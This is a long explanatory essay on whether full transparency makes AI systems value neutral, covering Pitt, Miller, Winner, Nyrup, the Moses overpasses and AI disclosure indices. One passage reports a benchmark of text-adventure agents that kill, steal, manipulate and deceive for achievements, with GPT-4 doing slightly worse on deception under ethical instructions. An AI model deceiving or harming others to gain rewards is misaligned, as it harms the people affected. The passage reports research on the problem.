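# Does complete transparency of an AI system make it value neutral?

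## What complete transparency and value neutrality mean

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job interview or parole. How to judge these systems depends partly on an older dispute in the philosophy of technology. According to the value neutrality thesis, artifacts embody no moral or political values, and only their uses can be good or bad. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used equally well to build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023) quotes this remark in *Technology and Neutrality* and observes that people assert the thesis far more often than they argue for it. The one clear exception he names is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended it at length in 2014. Many other philosophers reject the thesis, citing counterexamples such as sea dikes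 and benches with spikes that keep homeless people from lying down.

The hammer is an awkward comparison for AI, because looking at a trained model does not reveal what it will do. Some people therefore concede that AI systems carry values at present, and blame this on the fact that their design is hidden. Once everything about the system is known, they hold, it is a hammer again. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

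1. A tool carries its makers' values only through choices hidden from its users.
2. Complete transparency leaves nothing hidden.
3. An informed user who goes ahead anyway makes those choices their own.
4. So a completely transparent tool is neutral, and its user answers for what it does.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few authors defend all of it. Pitt defends neutrality for artifacts in general, whether or not anyone has disclosed their design. The philosopher Gregor Betz, writing about science rather than AI, wants researchers to state their uncertainties so that the people relying on the results can make the value judgments. The third step comes from ordinary thinking about consent, in which a patient who knows the risks and signs the form has accepted some responsibility.

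The full argument has an appeal that the plain hammer comparison lacks, because it is compatible with all of the critics' examples of biased systems and offers a remedy for each. It depends heavily on the word "only" in step 1, since without it a tool might also carry values through choices that everybody can see. The conclusion contains two claims, one about the tool and one about who is responsible for it, and a person could accept either without the other.

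### What there is to disclose

*The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (Nyrup, 2022) divides transparency into three requirements. Openness means that the relevant information reaches the right audience, or is at least accessible to them. Comprehensibility means that the audience can understand and use it. Both depend on explicitness, which means that the people disclosing the information are aware of it and can put it into words. A company that publishes seventy billion numbers meets the first requirement but fails the second for nearly every reader. A programmer who picked a cut-off because it seemed reasonable, and never thought about it again, may fail the third even while being candid.

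Nyrup also sorts transparency by what the information is about. Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants.

- *Epistemic transparency* covers how the system reached a score and how uncertain the score is: which facts about the applicant moved it, and how often scores like this one turn out wrong.
- *Retrospective value transparency* covers the values that shaped the design. Perhaps the developer, meaning the firm that designed and trained the system, cared most about limiting the bank's losses.
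- *Prospective value transparency* covers what relying on the system will promote or harm. Perhaps young people with no credit history will get fewer loans.

A firm can provide one of the last two kinds without the other. Its honest account of its motives is at best indirect evidence of what its product will do, just as a conflict-of-interest statement is indirect evidence about a drug trial. Nyrup thinks people outside the design process often need the prospective kind. It is also harder to provide, because it requires predicting consequences.

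A complete disclosure would have to include the code, the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, the system's purposes, the alternatives its designers rejected, and its measured effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the 100 indicators that the index's first two editions used to rate disclosure about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Of these, 32 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 concern the model itself; and 35 concern its distribution and use.

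One of the fullest attempts at complete transparency is Apertus, a family of language models led by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists five axes of openness: weights (the parameters), data, code, training recipes and values. The developers released intermediate versions so outsiders can compare the model before and after each stage of training. They also report ablations, experiments that vary one design choice, such as which model judged candidate answers, and measure the difference. These give at least a partial record of the options the developers rejected. The measured effects are mostly test results, though, and a developer cannot report on release day how the model will affect people once somebody builds it into a product.

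Apertus is unusual in how much it discloses. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria, all about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. No release met all 24. The average score was 8.9 and the highest was 18, even though the developers had already made the weights of all these models public. Releases that offered little beyond the weights scored between 1 and 10, while the 14 that also gave substantial access to code and data scored between 14 and 18. Later releases don't reliably disclose more than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell eleven times and rose six times.

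A defender of the argument can grant all of this. Complete transparency is a hypothetical state in which the relevant people have access to all these things and understand them, and the claim is about what would follow if a system ever reached it.

### Transparent to whom

It matters who "the relevant people" are, because opacity is a relation between a system and a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in 2009. Roughly, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know every element of it that bears on what they are trying to know. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another, and it can become clear to someone as they learn more about it.

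Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that discussions of the "black box" too often leave out to whom the system is opaque and how opaque it is. He distinguishes three cases. In shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how the system reached its result, but the institution using it could find out, as when a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided". In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. This is common in machine learning, where a program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. In deep opacity, the experts could not find out however hard they tried. A bank can end shallow opacity by explaining the result to the applicant, but standard opacity requires research, which may not remove it. If deep opacity exists, the systems that have it cannot be made completely transparent to anyone.

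At least three parties matter in the loan case: the developer, the user (the bank and its loan officers), and the decision subject (the applicant), who did not choose the system and may not know it exists. Step 3 of the argument refers only to the user, so a system could be transparent enough for step 3 while the applicant knows nothing about it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the transparency is for.

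Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes outward transparency, about the dealings between a system, its developers, its users and the media, from functional transparency, about the system's inner workings. Functional transparency is often much harder to achieve than outward transparency, which may be straightforward. Walmsley adds that complete understanding is in many cases "neither desired nor required". People are content to use machines they do not understand as long as the machines work and the parts they cannot see are roughly neutral, ethically and politically. In this usage, part of a system can be both hidden and neutral.

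### Four things "neutral" can mean

When people call a technology neutral they may be making any of four claims.

*The artifact embodies no values.* This is the value neutrality thesis proper. Heyndels states it strictly, as the claim that technological artifacts necessarily do not embody moral values. The word "necessarily" makes the thesis easy to attack, since one possible counterexample would refute it. He also mentions a weaker version, on which artifacts do embody values but the values always cancel out, and doubts that the idea of adding up values this way is intelligible. An OEB Insights essay denies that any technology is free of values, and finds some even in the design of chopsticks and forks.

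*The artifact does not steer its users.* They do what they would have done anyway, only faster or more cheaply. This is a causal claim that an experiment can test.

*The artifact favours no side in a dispute.* Anyone who claims this kind of neutrality has to name the dispute. For example, a referee's whistle is neutral between the two teams, but nobody expects it to be neutral between playing football and not playing.

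*The makers are not answerable for its effects.* Heyndels warns that developers can use talk of neutrality to escape responsibility for harm. Martin (2017), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, treats algorithms as value-laden while asking what their developers owe to the people affected later. But this claim is separate from the claim about embodied values. If a careless programmer's sorting routine crashes a hospital's records and someone dies, the programmer may well be to blame, even though alphabetical sorting expresses no moral view.

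Alphabetical order also shows how a system can meet one criterion and fail another. A ballot that lists candidates by surname follows a public rule that any voter can check. The rule doesn't mention party or policy, so it takes no side in a contest between parties, but it still steers votes toward the candidate listed first. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined more than 29,000 local elections in California, where a random draw of the alphabet has set the order of names since 1975. Because the order is random, the study could isolate the effect of being listed first, which was between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points of the vote after accounting for the number of candidates. Under a fixed alphabetical order, the same surnames would get that advantage in election after election, which is why California abandoned it. The random draw spreads the advantage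 among candidates but doesn't stop the steering, because one candidate is still listed first.

The argument at the start of this section switches between these meanings. Step 1 is about embodied values, the last clause of step 4 is about answerability, and the argument relies on step 3 to get from the first to the second.

### What makes a decision value-laden

In this debate, the opposite of "neutral" is "value-laden", which Nyrup defines first for decisions. A decision is contingent if someone with the same evidence, methods and resources could reasonably have chosen otherwise. A contingent decision is value-laden if the reasonable options differ in their potential effects on things people care about. A product such as a theory, model or algorithm is value-laden in a derived sense if a different choice in some contingent decision would have changed the product and its effects on things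 people care about.

Nyrup's example from science is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns a treatment by chance and compares the groups. These trials are good at showing whether a policy worked overall but poor at showing who gained and who lost. If most researchers run them, officials who care about equality will struggle to find evidence they can use, even though no researcher opposed equality. The developer of the loan system faces a similar choice, because it could train the system to predict missed payments within one year or over the whole life of the loan. Both options are sensible, but if they would lead the system to reject different applicants, the choice is value-laden even if the developer chose one year because those records were readily available.

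The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes four relations between values and choices, which Nyrup adopts. Values may consciously motivate a decision, justify it, or causally influence it, for instance through an unnoticed bias or an institution's habits. The decision may also affect things people value. Nyrup uses "value-laden" only for this last relation, so a decision can be value-laden even if nobody had values in mind when making it.

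Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, a later statement of the scheme, uses everyday cases to show that the relations can occur separately. (Ward counts unconscious motives as motives, whereas Nyrup's summary includes only conscious ones.) Peter becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his friends. Concern for animals justifies his choice but did not motivate it. Keira, who wants to save money, gives her son a list of the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and he picks the cutest. Her thrift shaped his choice but was not one of his reasons. A developer who trains a model on a dataset that someone else compiled is in much the same position as the son. City officials build pickleball courts that reopen old feuds, so their decision damages the town's cohesion, whatever they intended.

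Ward thinks that some disagreements over whether a choice is value-laden are only apparent, because the two parties have different relations between values and choices in mind. For example, an AI developer may say that the team had no agenda, and a critic may reply that the system turns away more people from one district than from another. Both may be right, because the developer is denying a motive while the critic is alleging an impact. Even choosing between two designs by coin toss would not resolve their disagreement, since it would remove the motive but the chosen design would still have its effects.

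By the same distinction, retrospective value transparency covers the values that motivated or influenced a decision, while prospective value transparency covers its impacts and the values that would justify relying on it. Under Nyrup's definition, whether a decision is value-laden depends on the options and their effects. The definition doesn't mention who knows about them, so step 1's claim that values enter a tool only through what its users cannot see needs a separate argument.

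## Can values be read off a complete blueprint?

Joseph Pitt's 2014 defence of neutrality includes a test that suits the transparency claim because it concerns an object with nothing hidden. Critics of neutrality often cite the low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly ordered to keep buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Pitt asks these critics to imagine the schematic of one overpass and point to the value. Presumably they will point to the arrow that marks the clearance between the road and the underside of the bridge. But the clearance is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one a human value and the other a measurement. He sees bricks, stones and pavement in the bridge itself, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

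Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. An artifact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's argument also draws on his definition of a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. If Moses preferred beaches without bus passengers, that preference was in Moses, and inspecting the concrete won't reveal it. If the argument succeeds, a user who receives a tool's complete blueprint receives no values with it.

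### The divided bench

Miller attacks both premises. He says the first confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can identify it. Pitt doesn't defend this premise explicitly, but Miller suspects it rests on Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction with no practical influence is meaningless, so a value that nobody can identify cannot matter. Miller replies that some values in technology are effective because people hardly notice them. A bench with high bars between the seats has much the same result as a law against sleeping in parks. The law might meet opposition, but most people who sit on the bench never think about the bars.

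Miller also objects to Pitt's definition of values as endorsements. Only people endorse things, so under that definition no artifact could contain a value. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open where values may be found. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, make the same objection and add that Pitt breaks his own rule that a definition of "value" must not settle the dispute in advance.

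Against the second premise, Miller points out that designers sometimes write their values down. One team built a computer-game environment to teach girls to program, and its design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. A reader of that file can do what Pitt says nobody can do with the schematic. (Miller doesn't think the values reside in the documents. The documents are evidence about the game.)

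Most artifacts come without such a statement, and for them Miller proposes a test that he calls the Values-Principle. An artifact may be said to embody certain values if it meets three conditions:

- it has a function that is value-laden;
- performing the function effectively requires certain physical features;
- nothing else reasonably justifies the presence of those features.

The divided bench clearly meets the first two conditions. Keeping people from lying down is a value-laden function, since it places a tidy park above the needs of people with nowhere else to sleep. The bars prevent people from lying down, and an undivided bench of the same length would not. The third condition is harder to settle, because someone from the parks department may say that the bars are armrests, which elderly people need in order to stand up. Whether that justification is reasonable depends on how high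 the bars are, how many there are, and perhaps whether the city also fitted them where nobody sleeps. If it is not reasonable, the bench embodies the values behind the exclusion.

A drawing of the bench shows the height of the bars, but to choose between the two explanations, a reader would also want the order to the manufacturer, the minutes of the meeting and the complaints that preceded it. A complete disclosure would include all of these. The more of them a reader has, the easier it is to apply the principle, so in this case the reader finds the value through disclosure.

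The principle gives only a sufficient condition, and Miller names cases it misses. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. No part of the camera was there to ignore Black faces, so the third condition fails. Miller still reads the case as a sign of what the makers tacitly assumed about their customers. Many complaints about machine learning resemble the camera case more than the bench case, so the Values-Principle will probably apply to relatively few AI systems.

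### The dike and the ridge

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller quotes, contrast a knife with a sea dike. A knife's function is to cut, which can serve good or bad ends, so its function can be separated from the values it serves. A sea dike's function is to protect people from flooding, and van de Poel and Kroes argue that this can hardly be separated from safety, the value people build dikes for. On their account, as Costa and Andrade report it, an artifact embodies a value under two conditions: its designed properties can contribute to the value in suitable circumstances, and its designers made it for that value. A dike too weak to hold back any water would fail the first condition, however good its builders' intentions. The value is also extrinsic, which means that it depends on something outside the dike, namely the people who live behind it.

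A defender of Pitt could still object that a natural ridge with the same height, slope and soil as the dike would keep the sea out equally well, yet nobody would say that it embodies a value. If a surveyor would report the same measurements for both, the value the dike is said to embody is not among them.

Heyndels can agree with all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because the surveyor's report leaves out what makes one of the two a dike. Describing an artifact as an artifact, and not just as a physical object, takes more than mass, shape and position. It also takes the concepts of function (what the thing is for) and intention (what its makers or users meant it to do). His main evidence is that artifacts can malfunction. A hole makes a dike a bad dike, while a gap in a ridge only changes the ridge's shape. Engineers, who know artifacts best, routinely describe them by their functions.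 Heyndels grants that a determined physicalist could resist this argument, but he thinks the burden of proof is now on the physicalist.

He adds that ordinary research can identify functions. Biologists establish what hearts are for, historians infer a builder's intentions from documents, and sociologists study functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together. Denying that functions can be identified empirically means rejecting much established science. And because people can morally approve or disapprove of intentions, a researcher who identifies what the divided bench is for has also identified a value in it. Unintended functions count too. A camera that works badly for Black customers contributes to inequality and goes against fairness, even if its makers meant no harm. So Pitt's second premise is false.

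Heyndels reaches this conclusion while rejecting Miller's case against both premises. To refute the first, Miller would need an artifact whose values nobody could identify, and the bench is only an artifact whose values people tend to overlook. Miller's other example is a blind admirer of archery who cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels answers that she might recognise one from how the archer talks or how long a shot takes. He adds that we always have to ask who is doing the identifying. Someone who can't program won't learn from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer still might. As for the second premise, a defender of neutrality can say that a warning sign's message is not in the paint and exists only because people read it. Heyndels thinks this reply works against anyone who has conceded that a sign is only a physical object.

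The remark about Twitter's code is a problem for the transparency claim. If embodied values must be identifiable, as Pitt's first premise requires, then the people best placed to identify them are those for whom the system is completely transparent.

### Too many values to name

Heyndels refutes the strong thesis that artifacts cannot embody moral values, but he leaves room for weaker ones. Pitt's wording often supports the strong reading, but Costa and Andrade quote a passage in which Pitt lists three versions of the thesis and says he has mainly been defending a weaker one. He holds that even if artifacts embody values, so many values go into each artifact that the claim that they do is insignificant.

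Pitt's example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university. The president sees prestige in it, the players see a professional career, and other people think it betrays what a university is for. Building it also involved many decisions, each reflecting somebody's values, and Pitt thinks choosing one value as the stadium's own would be arbitrary. Heyndels's argument doesn't directly address this version. Transparency might even seem to strengthen it, since a complete record of an AI system would list thousands of decisions.

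Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt confuses an artifact's function with people's motives for making it and the uses they find for it. A chair that someone throws in a fight is still for sitting on. By the same reasoning, nobody can learn what a stadium is for from a bricklayer's wish for wages. Miller adds that physical features limit the plausible interpretations. If the university had not cared about football, it would have built something smaller.

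A lending system that reflects forty debatable choices about whom to reject is not neutral, even if nobody can name the most important one. Nyrup's definition of "value-laden" applies to one decision at a time and doesn't require a single value, so a long record of decisions makes the definition easier to apply.

Pitt uses the word "trivial" in his conclusion for a similar reason. He accepts that values enter every human decision, including engineers' decisions, and infers that calling technology value-laden adds nothing. Miller answers that artifacts outlast decisions. The designers of the New York subway could have planned for passengers with disabilities, but they built staircases and narrow platforms, and making the whole network accessible now would mean digging up much of it. A committee can reverse a policy at its next meeting, but the subway's stairs are still there even though people's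 views about what they owe disabled passengers have changed greatly.

### What a complete file would contain

Suppose someone publishes the complete file on an overpass and says that doing so makes the overpass neutral. The file either includes the purposes behind the design or leaves them out.

If a blueprint leaves out purposes and design decisions, it resembles Pitt's schematic. Readers will find no values in it, but only because the compiler removed the parts where they would have looked for them. They also couldn't tell whether the overpass's low clearance was a policy, a way to save money or a mistake. Such a description of an overpass is incomplete, and the definition of complete transparency explicitly requires both purposes and design decisions.

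If the file includes the purposes, it may contain a memo that gives the bridge's clearance and the reason for it. A reader can then answer Pitt by pointing to the memo, which makes the value visible without changing the height of the bridge.

This dilemma shows that a file can't remove a value from a thing by describing it, but it doesn't prove that every artifact carries moral values. The full file on a bread knife may record no purpose beyond slicing bread. A record of purposes also won't always expose a problem, because the makers of the HP camera could have published every intention they had without mentioning skin colour. In such cases the value shows up in the measured effects, which a complete disclosure would also have to include.

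Pitt's best answer is that the memo is about Moses. In *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) argues that any normativity in designing, making and using artifacts lies in the values of the people who make the decisions. He writes that the emphasis should be on "the decision-makers, not on the objects". On this view, the complete file describes a neutral object and the people who made decisions about it.

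This answer applies to functions as much as to values. If the overpass's purpose is a fact only about people, then so is the fact that it is an overpass. Pitt could accept this, but he would then have shown only that concrete is neutral, which nobody disputed. It is also doubtful that a fact that depends on people must be about them rather than about the thing. Miller borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is one, yet anyone who denies this is wrong about the piece of paper.

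Even if Pitt is right, his view doesn't help a defender of transparency. On his view, the overpass was already neutral while the memo lay in a locked drawer, and publishing the memo changed nothing. The transparency argument assumes that hidden choices put the makers' values into a tool and that disclosure removes them. Anyone who uses Pitt's reasoning to defend the conclusion that a transparent system is neutral has to give up the assumption that hidden choices put values into it, and with it the reason for wanting disclosure.

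Attributing purposes to people also doesn't change the effects of what they build. Whether a bus fits under a bridge depends on the bridge and the bus. An investigator can find out whether the clearance was a value-laden decision in Nyrup's sense without knowing what Moses was thinking, by asking whether the planners could reasonably have chosen another height and whether that would have changed who reached the beach.

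### Machines that choose

Pitt extended his view to AI in a chapter for the anthology *Technology Ethics* (Robson and Tsou, 2023). According to Costa and Andrade, he traces the bias in face recognition to the programmers, who trained the algorithms with biased instructions and data. They object that a system may treat people unfairly even if its programmers had no bias. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023) argues against a related strategy, which confines the influence of values to the data and to the decisions people make with the output. That strategy omits the value-laden design choices inside the learning program.

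In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use Pitt's own definition to argue against him. Pitt ties values to decisions, which a bridge doesn't make. But an artificial agent, meaning a system that pursues goals in some environment without step-by-step human direction, chooses between options, and to do so it must rank them. If part of the agent ranks options by how honest or harmful they are, and the agent reliably acts on the ranking, they see no reason to deny that it embodies the corresponding value. They don't extend this to every machine that behaves well. A cash machine, for example, reports balances truthfully because it follows instructions, and it contains no representation of honesty.

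Their evidence comes from a benchmark that Pan and colleagues built in 2023 from 134 text adventure games, with labels for thirteen kinds of wrongdoing such as killing, stealing and manipulation. In one set-up, an agent trained to collect the games' achievements was given an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgments. It scored each available action for immorality, which made the agent less likely to choose the worse ones. With the conscience, the agent did better in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another set-up, the agent was GPT-4, a language model, with or without instructions to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. With the instructions, it did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else.

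These agents meet Pitt's demand in two different ways. The ethical instructions are in plain English, so a reader of the full specification can point to the sentence about lying. Nobody could do that with the parameters of the artificial conscience, but researchers can identify its values empirically by running the agent with and without it and measuring the difference. Publishing the instructions or the parameters would not make either agent neutral.

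Pitt could reply that a scoring network does not endorse anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents are conscious, and they would accept a machine that does ethics the way it plays chess. If endorsement requires a mind, their argument fails on Pitt's definition, although he would then be relying on the part of the definition that Miller calls question-begging. Their argument is also weak where it describes the unmodified agents as value-free. One game counts eliminating a villain as an achievement, so an agent that seeks achievements has a reason to shoot him. Someone chose to reward achievements, and a different reward would have produced different behavior. The agent was therefore value-laden by Nyrup's definition even before anyone modified it.

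In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that values cannot be in code at all, because code is computational and values are social, and the meaning of a value such as privacy or equality changes with time and place. They locate the relationship between AI and values in the sociotechnical system, meaning the code together with the people who design it, supply its data, pay for it and act on its output. They criticise van de Poel, who has extended his account of embedded values to AI, for leaving it unclear whether those values are in the code or in how the code works with its surroundings.

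Their main example is an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that researchers placed on a social network. The wording was gender-neutral, but the network showed it to fewer women than men. The network auctions each viewing to advertisers and favours high bids. Sellers of consumer goods pay extra to reach young women, so it cost more to show the job advertisement to women. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the gender bias came from the code in combination with the bidders, their money and their ideas about who buys what, and was not in the code itself.

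Someone who read every line of the auction program might find nothing about women in it, which seems to concede a point to Pitt. But complete transparency would have to cover much more than the program. To explain why women did not see the advertisement, a disclosure would have to include the other advertisers and what they were willing to pay. Even if the network published all of that, the advertisement would still reach fewer women than men until somebody changed the bids or the auction rule.

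## Winner: designs that settle questions before anyone uses them

Nobody had to misuse the social network for its job advertisement to reach fewer women. The auction rule and the rival bids were in place before the employer placed the advertisement. The political theorist Langdon Winner based a general argument on similar cases in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), long before online advertising existed.

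Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He admits that looking for politics in objects seems mistaken at first, since we usually attribute it only to people. But he objects to seeing technologies as neutral tools because somebody chooses a device's design before anyone uses it, and that choice may already have fixed who can afford it, who can get past it and whose job it replaces. Winner calls such consequences of a device "logically and temporally prior to any of its professed uses", so anyone who judges only the uses will miss them. They are prior in time because the design comes first, and presumably logically prior because they occur whether people use the device well or badly.

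One of Winner's examples is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, McCormick installed pneumatic moulding machines there at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers ran them, and as a way of making castings they were a failure, since the castings were worse and more expensive than before. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then they had helped him destroy the union of skilled moulders, which was why he had installed them.

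Winner distinguishes two ways a technology can be political. Sometimes the invention, design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a particular community, although another design could have settled it differently. He calls other technologies inherently political because they require, or are strongly compatible with, particular relations of power, and redesigning them would make little difference.

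### The tomato harvester

Researchers at the University of California began developing a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass down each row. Crews of pickers used to go through a field three or four times, leaving the unripe fruit for later. By 1980 the newest machines also sorted the tomatoes electronically. Because the harvester handles tomatoes roughly, researchers bred tougher varieties, which tasted worse.

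The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large growers. A price of $50,000 comes to one dollar a ton when spread over 50,000 tons of tomatoes but $50 a ton over 1,000 tons, so a machine that saves a large farm money can cost a small one more than its pickers did. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though it produced many more tons. Other changes in farming may account for part of this fall, but the machine's price makes it easy to see how the harvester contributed. Winner uses an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

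Winner knew of nobody who thought the harvester was the result of a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, expressly cleared its developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. Winner instead blames a long-standing pattern in which research at public agricultural universities tended to favour big agribusiness, which biased the outcome in advance. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's term "formal bias" covers such cases. Zielinski, however, argues in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?* that the politics of the tomato were more intentional than Winner allowed and had deep links to racism. Winner's argument doesn't depend on whether Zielinski is right.

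The harvester's effects did not depend on secrecy either. A public university did the research. One historian published an account of the machine's early development in 1968, and two economists published a study of its costs and social effects in 1970. A small grower could have known every detail of the harvester, down to the wiring of the sorter, and still been unable to afford one. This is a counterexample to the first step of the transparency argument, that values enter a tool only through hidden choices. Fuller disclosure would mainly have informed prospective buyers, who did not include the pickers.

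Under Nyrup's definition, the harvester is value-laden only if its developers could reasonably have chosen otherwise. Winner says people make such choices when they decide whether to develop and adopt a technology, and when they decide on its particular features. As an example of the second, he mentions the electronic sorters that engineers later added to the basic machine, which changed its effects on wealth and power in Californian farming.

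The distinction matters for a lawsuit in which farmworkers' attorneys charged the university with spending tax money on projects that benefited a few private interests. The university answered that accepting the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". In saying this, the university treated the matter as a yes-or-no decision, but a university could continue practical research and still ask, at the design stage, what size of farm the machine would suit.

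### Neglect and necessity

During the 1970s, disabled people in the United States pointed out that many buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures kept them from moving about freely, and so from taking part in public life. The harvester had sponsors who stood to gain, but Winner thinks these designs arose much more from long neglect than from anyone's intention. Concealment also had little to do with the exclusion. A flight of steps is about as transparent as a design can be, but a person in a wheelchair still can't climb it. Campaigners got other people to see the steps as an injustice, but disabled people couldn't get in until the buildings were rebuilt.

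Winner's clearest example of an inherently political technology is the atom bomb. Because it is so lethal, whoever has one needs a centralised, rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable. This is true of democracies and dictatorships alike, and democracies must also try to keep these habits of command from spreading to the rest of public life. No alternative design avoids the problem, so the only decision is whether to have the bomb. Publishing its complete workings would not loosen the chain of command and would probably tighten it, because more people would know how to build a bomb or interfere with one.

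Few technologies are as clear-cut. The strong claim, that a technology *requires* certain relations of power, goes back at least to Friedrich Engels, who told the anarchists in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution. The weaker claim is that a technology is *compatible* with some arrangement. Advocates of solar power said it was compatible with local democracy. Winner was doubtful, since he expected solar power's social effects to depend on how people configured the equipment and the institutions around it. He also left open whether large industrial systems need hierarchical management or have simply tended to get it. The historian Alfred Chandler had argued that the railways needed it, while believers in self-management pointed to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-run plants in Yugoslavia.

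Disclosure can help in these disputes. When a manager says that a plant can't run without a strict hierarchy, outsiders can test the claim only if they can look inside. They may find that the hierarchy benefits the managers but isn't needed to run the machinery. If they find that the plant does need it, the people who work there will still have to take orders.

### The Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous and most disputed example is about the overpasses above Long Island's parkways, which are landscaped roads for pleasure driving. There are about two hundred overpasses, and some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner accepts the story that Robert Moses kept them low to stop twelve-foot buses, and so the people who depended on buses, from reaching the public park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

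The bridges are a good test of transparency because their height was never hidden, but the reason for it was. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) quotes Lee Koppelman, a Long Island planner, recalling how he measured some of them. He noticed how low one bridge looked, measured the next with his arm, then left the parkway, bought a yardstick and found that another cleared eleven feet at the kerb. He says he knew at once what Moses had done. But his measurements, like Pitt's imaginary schematic, showed only the height, and people have argued ever since about what he inferred from it.

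The inference rests on one witness, Sidney Shapiro, an engineer and close associate of Moses. Robert Caro drew on an interview with Shapiro for *The Power Broker*, his 1974 biography of Moses. Caro reports that Moses instructed Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses, which would then have to take long, slow trips on local roads. He adds that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups found these very hard to get. Brasuell (2021), in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, notes that Caro's footnotes cite only Shapiro for the anecdote, and that the lack of a second source or a written order has kept the debate going.

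Joerges raises several objections:

- Parkways across the country excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. He found one exception at the time, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to.
- Long Island already had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people could reach the beaches without the parkways.
- Raising the bridges would have been expensive, and with other routes available there was little reason to pay for it.

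He calls Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and a "structural racist", though one who never pursued explicitly racist schemes. Cannato, in *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, cites the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, attributed their height to cost. Cannato also cites a bus company's summer 1937 timetable, which lists several daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach. The timetable is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Caro's account the buses went to the beach by local roads.

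Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the clearances of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound Southern State as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that clearances on the Southern State were usually at least a foot lower than on the other parkways. This seriously weakens the suggestion that Moses was only following custom.

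It doesn't establish why he departed from it. Saving money would also explain a lower bridge. Route Fifty's *New York State 'Bridge Strikes' Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015) also reports that stone arch bridges on the parkways of the lower Hudson Valley tend to clear between 8 and 11 feet. If buses really stood twelve feet tall, they wouldn't have fitted under those bridges either, and lowering a bridge by another foot would have kept out nothing more. But arches are higher in the middle than at the kerb, so the extra foot may have mattered for some buses. Settling this would require comparing the shapes of the arches with the buses of the 1920s.

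Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, doubt that anyone can settle the matter. They treat the bridge story as an urban legend that keeps changing no matter how often people debunk it, and hold that technology "does and does not have politics". They also accuse Joerges of writing as if Moses's true intentions were nearly established. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replies that his case never depended on those intentions, and that he doubts that Winner's thesis holds for any artifact.

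Woolgar and Cooper are too pessimistic, at least about the intention. Whether Moses gave Shapiro an order is an ordinary historical question, even if the evidence for answering it may be gone. The intention looks plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is one man's word, bridges that are lower than their neighbours, and a vetoed railway line that fits the same pattern. Latour (2022) thinks it is always hard to infer a designer's intention from a design. He points out that the service stairs in Haussmann's Paris, which kept servants apart from their employers, were later used by students.

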